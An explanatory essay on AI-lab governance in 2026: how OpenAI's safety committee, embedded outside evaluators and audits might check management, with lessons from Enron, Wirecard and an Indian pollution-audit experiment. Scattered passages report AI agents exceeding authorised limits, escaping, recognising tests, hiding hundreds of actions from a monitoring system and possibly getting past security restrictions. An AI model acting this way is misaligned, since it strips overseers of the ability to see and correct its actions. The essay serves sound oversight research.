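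The committee has the final say on releases such as Astra's, according to a TechCrunch report relayed in Ukrainian by Сизов (2026) in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*. If that is accurate, the committee must at least have allowed the release. OpenAI does not appear to have published the committee's decision, its reasons or any conditions it set. Kolter had not commented publicly on the recent incidents by 11 September, and OpenAI did not answer TechCrunch's question about his view of the company's approach to safety.

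The committee had little written guidance for that decision. OpenAI's safety framework dated from April 2025 and contained no specific safeguards for a Critical model, because the company had planned to add them before any model reached that level. Not For Private Gain pointed out that OpenAI had designated Astra as Critical without adding them. The company had said on 18 August that it would update the framework, and it had a list of new protections for Astra, such as isolated testing and extra monitoring. But when directors have to judge protections that managers are still devising, they have no standard set in advance to check them against.

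In late September OpenAI paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models after another incident. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported the same month that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. The SSC, managers or both could have made either decision, and no public evidence shows that the committee ordered them. Managers may also withdraw a model because they expect the committee to refuse its release, so the committee can have an effect without voting.

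It may also have become less clear who prepares the committee's safety reports. OpenAI's head of safety systems announced his departure in July. *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026) relays a *Financial Times* report that the company disbanded its preparedness team at the end of that month and divided the work among existing teams. OpenAI denied this and told Constantin that the research leaders for each type of risk all report to the head of safety, Saachi Jain. Both sides agree that senior staff in different teams are responsible for different risks, but they disagree about whether a preparedness team still exists. The SSC needs to know whether one person still has to combine the risks into a single assessment and sign it.

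### The coalition's criticisms

Not For Private Gain published its review in early September, when OpenAI had less than two months left to meet the one-year deadlines in its agreements with California and Delaware. The group's members opposed the restructuring, so they were looking for faults, but they gave OpenAI credit in several places and marked many commitments as presumably met.

Staffing was one of the main complaints from the coalition, which found no public evidence that the Foundation had anyone whose job was to help the SSC oversee the company. The Foundation's announced hires were for grants and general operations, and it still had no chief executive. The SSC could be borrowing the PBC's employees, which would give it expertise but leave it dependent on people whose managers it oversees.

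The review also criticised the two boards' overlapping membership and the directors' business ties. It counted six of the ten Foundation directors at the time as having commercial links to OpenAI or its market. Taylor runs Sierra, which builds chatbots on OpenAI's models, and the directors who joined in July, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run companies that are OpenAI customers. D'Angelo, the only SSC member among the six, runs Quora, whose chatbot service, Poe, is a major OpenAI customer.

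A customer's interests can differ from an investor's. Quora might want a new model sooner, but it would also suffer if that model caused a scandal. The coalition asked the PBC's board to publish its standard for deciding which directors are independent.

Disclosure may be the easiest of the problems to fix. The coalition asked OpenAI to state when and how the SSC had used its powers, what resources it has, and what staff told it as the Hugging Face problem developed. It also asked for the contract language that defines "safety and security", because the committee's approval right covers only decisions that fall under that definition. OpenAI could disclose all of this without publishing the technical details of a model.

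OpenAI has since partly addressed one complaint. On 9 September the Foundation's new director, Paul Christiano, published his reasons for joining the board and the SSC. He serves only on the nonprofit's board, as the coalition had asked, though he may not meet California's exact wording. The OpenAI Foundation described him as an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate.

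Christiano now thinks there is a meaningful risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI "in the very near term". He also wrote that the usual way of training agents, by rewarding results, could lead them to undermine human control and hide what they had done, and that the recent incidents suggest this is more than a theoretical possibility. At least one committee member therefore sees the July attack as evidence of a problem deeper than weak network security. Christiano joined the committee after Astra's release had begun, so he had no vote on it.

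His appointment does not give the committee full-time staff. OpenAI must also publish an annual report on its progress toward its mission. The restructuring closed in late October 2025, so the first report was due around late October 2026, and OpenAI had not published it by early September. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to answer the questions about the SSC in that report, but the agreement does not require that much detail.

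### The dismissed researchers' letter

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, one of the two outside organisations that examined the agents' behaviour.

The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that OpenAI was looking for the source of a leak about the internal design of its models. Security staff asked three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had set their messages to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher, to disappear. The company dismissed all three a week later.

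OpenAI says the fired employees broke clear rules on handling sensitive information. In a statement to NPR, included in KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, it added that each had done so more than once and that the problem went beyond their contacts with an outside evaluator. It has not published the details. A company with valuable secrets has good reason to investigate leaks, and it may not be able to explain a dismissal fully without revealing the information it wants to protect.

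The researchers deny sharing confidential information outside the company and allege that the stated reasons were pretexts. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over firing of safety team members*, reports that Korbak was told, though not in writing, that he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR. Wang said that OpenAI dismissed her over access to an executive's email, access that she had needed for recruiting and had asked the company to remove. Greenblatt denied being the source of the leak.

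On 8 October Korbak, Wang and Balesni published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the SSC, the Mission Advisory Council and OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group. They wrote that their dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns or work with outside experts. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside evaluators in the company, to avoid changes that would make its models' reasoning harder to monitor, and to set clear rules for employees who work with outsiders. A research leader at OpenAI told staff in a memo that the company "strongly" agreed with the recommendations and did not dismiss people for raising concerns.

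OpenAI says its policies were clear, but Korbak and his colleagues say the company was still developing its policies for the Hugging Face investigation while the investigation was under way. The SSC could check this by asking for the rules as they stood in August, the file from the leak investigation and the messages that OpenAI objected to. It could also interview the three researchers without managers present. The directors could do all this without taking the researchers' side, and they might well conclude that OpenAI was right.

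The SSC has a particular reason to look into the dismissals. OpenAI had publicly cited the SSC's oversight of the Hugging Face review, and about five weeks after publishing the results, it dismissed two people who had worked on the review. The letter also states that Balesni had discussed his work on keeping models monitorable with board members, and that rumours inside the company concerned a board-level memo. If employees now think that talking to a director is risky, the SSC will lose one of its few sources of information outside the management chain. That could happen even if the dismissals were justified, because employees who don't know which rule their colleagues broke may avoid doing anything similar.

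OpenAI could object that discipline is a matter for managers. The SSC's powers cover safety and security, but the contract is unpublished, so it is hard to tell whether those powers extend to the treatment of safety staff. WorldCom's audit committee did not have to settle such a question, because Cynthia Cooper was still employed when she brought it her evidence. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote to the SSC after they had lost their jobs and their access to OpenAI's records.

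*Twenty House Democrats press OpenAI over fired safety researchers* (Constantin, 2026) describes the lawmakers' letter of 29 October, which gave Altman until 13 November to answer 11 sets of questions. They asked what the researchers had shared and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns. They also noted that the company's reply to an earlier letter, on 31 August, had not mentioned the two employees who warned executives about monitoring. They asked OpenAI to keep its most capable models paused until independent oversight was in place, although the SSC already existed to provide it. The committee does not appear to have replied publicly to the researchers' letter.

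## Giving directors information that management does not control

A safety committee that doubts a reassuring report from managers can ask for a second one. The second report helps less if it would be wrong in the same cases as the first.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 models (20%) are unsafe, and management's test passes 95% of the safe models and 40% of the unsafe ones. Then 760 safe models and 80 unsafe ones pass, so a committee that sees a pass still faces a 9.5% risk (80 out of 840) that the model is unsafe.

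Suppose another team writes a second report from the same test logs and makes the same errors. The same 840 models pass, so the risk is still 9.5% and the directors have learned nothing new. Suppose instead that an outsider runs a separate test, with errors unrelated to management's. This test passes 95% of safe models and wrongly passes 10% of unsafe ones. Now 722 safe models and 8 unsafe ones pass both tests, and the risk falls to about 1.1%.

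Part of this improvement comes from the outsider's better test. But even a test as weak as management's would bring the risk down to 4.2% if its errors were independent of management's. Real tests often share errors, for instance because a model recognises both as tests. If the outsider passes half of the unsafe models that passed management's test, the risk is 5.2%. The second test also holds up 38 safe models that would otherwise have gone ahead.

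### Internal audit

Schuett describes three lines of control. The first is the teams that build and sell the product, the second is the risk staff who advise and challenge those teams, and the third is the internal auditors, who report to the board. A chief risk officer gives the board an estimate of how large a risk is, and the head of internal audit tells the board how far to trust that estimate.

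At an AI developer, internal auditors could review how the company chooses its tests, sit in on discussions of the results and question convenient interpretations. They could hire an outside team to try to breach the company's security. They could attend meetings and read documents to find out whether staff follow the safety framework or only fill in its forms. Auditors with enough technical skill could test for themselves whether a model behaves deceptively.

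Schuett concedes that internal audits would annoy people and could delay a release by weeks or months. Managers often find informal ways to influence auditors who are officially independent, so he wants outside reviewers as well. He also expects a shortage of people who know both auditing and AI, and there is no established method for auditing a frontier developer. Adding more reviewers can leave gaps if each assumes that another has covered a subject.

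The studies cited in support of internal audit for AI link it to stronger controls, better fraud prevention and better financial results, but this may be because well-run companies have better auditors. Another study found a decline in perceived risk, though actual risk may not have fallen. The evidence for the proposal comes from other industries, including WorldCom, where internal auditors reported an accounting fraud to the audit committee.

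Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing Team does some of this work. It looks for ways the company's safety methods could fail, and it drafted an internal review of a 2025 report on whether Claude might sabotage the company's work. METR read the unredacted report and the draft review when it examined the same question from outside. To serve as internal audit in Schuett's sense, such a team would also need to report to the directors independently of management.

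### Staff, lawyers and employees

A committee could also employ a few evaluators of its own to read test logs between meetings, keep a list of every test the company starts, and rerun a sample of those tests. Members would then arrive at meetings with questions that did not come from management's briefing paper. OpenAI's agreement with California does not expressly give the company's safety committee a budget for such staff.

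The committee would sometimes need its own lawyer as well. At the Post Office, legal privilege became a reason to keep a review from most of the directors. A lawyer who worked for the directors could have told them whether they were entitled to read it.

Schuett and colleagues suggest that an AI ethics board could commission outside audits or tests that attack a model's safeguards. They warn that other teams might then do their own assessments less thoroughly. A safety committee with its own staff would face the same problem, and a handful of people could check only a small part of the work of a company with thousands of employees. The case for staff rests mostly on analogy with audit committees, which have the legal power to hire advisers. Evidence that separates the effect of staff from the effect of a diligent committee is hard to find.

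The evidence is better for giving employees a direct line to directors, because employees exposed many of the frauds that Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied. But that evidence is about fraud, and an engineer who thinks a test is too weak may have no document to prove it. Schuett and colleagues add that employees have to know about the channel and trust it, and that someone receiving the complaints needs relevant experience.

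To rebuild trust after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, its safety committee could tell employees in writing that speaking to committee members never breaks confidentiality rules. It could also require managers to notify the committee before they dismiss anyone who has spoken to a member. The directors would then hear the reasons before the employee lost access to the evidence, and managers could still make justified dismissals.

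### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) wrote in January that outside evaluators often get limited access to models, little information and little time. Developers have since let evaluators work on site and examine training records and internal systems as well as the finished model.

These arrangements grew out of smaller reviews. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D"* covers a section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. For that review, METR saw five passages that the public version leaves out and got answers to more than two dozen questions. METR (2026) updated its original review because Anthropic planned to change the report. An outside review can thus lead to a better document, although METR's summary does not show that this review changed any decision about a model.

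METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR could tell readers that the companies had not removed anything important to the report's conclusions, except where noted.

The later agreements differ a good deal in what evaluators can see and publish.

| Arrangement in 2026 | Access | Main limits | Publication |
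|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, announced 15 October | Six people with company computers, office space and about the same internal access as Anthropic's risk assessors | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | No veto for Anthropic, which can require narrow redactions; METR can criticise them publicly |
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, 21 July to 11 August | One researcher from each, with internal code, documents and some technical staff | Escorts on site, and computers that stayed on the premises | A broad summary; OpenAI could redact it, and the evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions |
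| Apollo Research at OpenAI, announced 16 November | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring records | OpenAI approves the employees they may interview | Two reports; OpenAI may remove confidential material, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI, announced 16 November | Six weeks with selected models and tests of their behaviour | Only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved | No results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

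The Anthropic terms come from CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They apply only to METR, the one evaluator in the highest of Anthropic's three tiers. SecureBio, a nonprofit that reviews biological risks, is in the lowest tier and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

Anthropic has reason to worry that a leak of its model architecture would help competitors. But the architecture also affects how much of its reasoning a model writes down, and therefore how well people can monitor it. METR can measure this in a finished model, but it would find it harder to warn directors about a design the company is still considering.

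Anthropic compared the arrangement to the resident examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Bank examiners have legal powers, whereas METR has access because Anthropic agreed to it. Resident examiners can also fail to act on warnings. Wells Fargo's federal regulator later found that its own examiners had known in early 2010 of 700 whistleblower complaints about the bank's sales practices, years before the scandal, and had not followed them up properly.

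METR and Redwood found a way for agents at OpenAI to hide hundreds of their actions from the company's monitoring system, and a possible way for its coding agents to get past security restrictions, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI said it had fixed every flaw affecting the safeguards it actually uses, but the evaluators had not verified this. Earlier in the year, a METR employee spent three weeks on a similar exercise at Anthropic and also found new vulnerabilities, according to METR. These trials are direct evidence that outsiders with enough access can find serious flaws in safeguards a developer is already using.

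OpenAI received a 61-page report on the pilot, while the public got only the summary. The reasons for withholding the details from the public hardly apply to directors, who have a duty to protect the company's secrets. OpenAI's safety committee could ask for all 61 pages and invite the two researchers back to test the repairs. An agreement could also require evaluators to send their full findings to the committee and management at the same time.

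In the separate investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, the evaluators first had to notice that evidence was missing. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that a planned two-day visit grew to six days over three visits, and that a more complete set of transcripts arrived only on the last visit, after the researchers had pointed out gaps. They also had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.)

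### The dispute over OpenAI's November agreements

In September Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access", but the November agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire give them much less. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She told Boise State Public Radio that only two of them seem to be allowed to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

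If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo's terms require it to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. In the earlier example of the escaping model, a tester not on the approved list could not tell Apollo about the escapes in confidence.

Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the findings. This protection is useful because readers can then treat the gap as a reason for suspicion.

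The scope of the work is narrow too. METR will first examine one large training run, which OpenAI acknowledges is less than METR had proposed. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomed the choice of evaluators but noted that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. A board committee needs that check, which internal auditors would normally provide.

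OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no agreed standards yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators. It has some reason for caution, because someone who works inside one developer could carry valuable secrets to another. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, though it believes neither exposed sensitive information. But the need for secrecy explains limits on what evaluators publish better than limits on which employees they may hear from.

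### When the company chooses and pays the watcher

Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned $52 million from the company in 2000, more than half of it for non-audit work. When partners met in February 2001 to decide whether to keep Enron as a client, they noted that the fees could reach $100 million a year. Carl Bass, an accounting specialist at Andersen, had objected to some of Enron's methods. Enron's chief accounting officer complained about him, and in March Andersen stopped him from advising on Enron's accounts.

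Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in June 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion in cash probably did not exist. Its auditor, EY, had approved its accounts for about a decade. The *Financial Times* reported that for three years EY had relied on documents from Wirecard and a trustee, without checking with the Singapore bank that supposedly held much of the money. In 2023 Germany's audit regulator fined EY €500,000 and barred it from taking on new audits of listed and other major companies for two years.

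EY said in its defence that an elaborate fraud had deceived it, and it eventually refused to sign the 2019 accounts. By then Wirecard's supervisory board, the outside directors who oversee management in a German company, had hired another firm, KPMG, for a special audit. KPMG reported in April 2020 that it could not verify most of the profits Wirecard claimed from business through partner companies. Unlike EY, KPMG had no earlier approval of those profits to defend, and it had been hired to check specific allegations.

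The Wirecard case also shows that a board gains only limited protection by hiring the auditor itself. German supervisory boards were already responsible for hiring auditors, but EY still did not check with the bank. A safety committee that chooses an evaluator therefore needs to ask what evidence the evaluator got directly and what it accepted from management.

Management can distort results by choosing which reports the committee sees, even if every evaluator is honest. In the opening example, suppose management privately hires three independent evaluators, each of which wrongly passes 10% of unsafe models, and shows the committee only a favourable report. An unsafe model will get at least one pass 27% of the time. A model with a favourable report then has a 2.8% chance of being unsafe, although the directors think the chance is 1.1%. The committee can prevent this by choosing the evaluator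 before the test and requiring that every report be sent to it.

METR avoids the most obvious problem by not accepting payment from developers for its evaluations. In August 2026 it announced about $71 million in funding commitments from the previous six months, so it does not need their fees. But developers supply free access and computing credits, and METR could not do this work without their cooperation. OpenAI compensates some evaluators with money or subsidised computing and says that payment never depends on the result, according to a blog summary of its 2025 policy by Stan Ventures, a marketing company.

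Evaluators' dependence on access has already affected what they write. METR and Redwood said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had shaped how they drafted, edited and redacted the Hugging Face report. They stood by their findings and said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. They deserve credit for disclosing this, but a committee reading the report should know that they had a reason to soften it.

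Negotiations can loosen a developer's control over what outside evaluators publish. People familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publication on 5 October. Both companies disputed parts of this account. Ten days later, Anthropic announced that it could not veto METR's findings. More than 200 researchers had signed a public letter calling for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. Public pressure may have helped, but the companies can change voluntary terms again when it fades.

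### Audits required by law

A law could take some of these choices away from developers. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required yearly outside audits for developers of the largest models, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The state's later law, SB 53, does not require an outside audit.

Illinois's SB 315 provides for independent audits of large frontier developers. An auditor needs a standard to check against, and for now the most detailed one is usually the developer's own safety framework. Directors could learn from such an audit whether managers keep the company's promises, but they would learn much less about whether those promises are strict enough.

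AB 1405, a 2025 California bill, proposed a public register of AI auditors. Auditors would have to enrol before carrying out audits that state law requires, and the public could use the register to report their misconduct. A register would help a committee find evaluators and check their history, but enrolment would not prove that they are competent, just as being licensed and well known did not prove it for Andersen and EY.

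The EU's Code of Practice asks developers that sign it to use independent outside evaluators in many cases, with exceptions such as when they cannot find a suitable one. Charnock and colleagues point out that the code calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term. The White House accord also includes independent evaluation but does not set out how it should work.

The best evidence that the rules for hiring auditors matter comes from a pollution experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan published in 2013. Factories there chose and paid their own environmental auditors, who reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke. The true figure was 59%. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others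 repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accuracy.

Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories in that group cut their pollution. The experiment changed several rules at once, so it does not show how much of the effect came from who paid the auditors. But it is much stronger evidence than a comparison of companies that chose their own auditors, because factories got the new rules at random.

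A government could copy most of this for AI. It could charge developers a fee, assign evaluators from a register and pay other evaluators to repeat a sample of the tests. The evaluators' full reports could go to the developer's safety committee as well as to the regulator.

Two differences make the system harder to run for AI models. A second inspector can measure the same chimney with the same instrument, but two competent evaluators may reasonably choose different tests for a model and disagree about what the results mean. Random assignment also requires a pool of qualified evaluators, which is already small. METR has worked inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, and the developers have discussed barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time, which would shrink the pool further.
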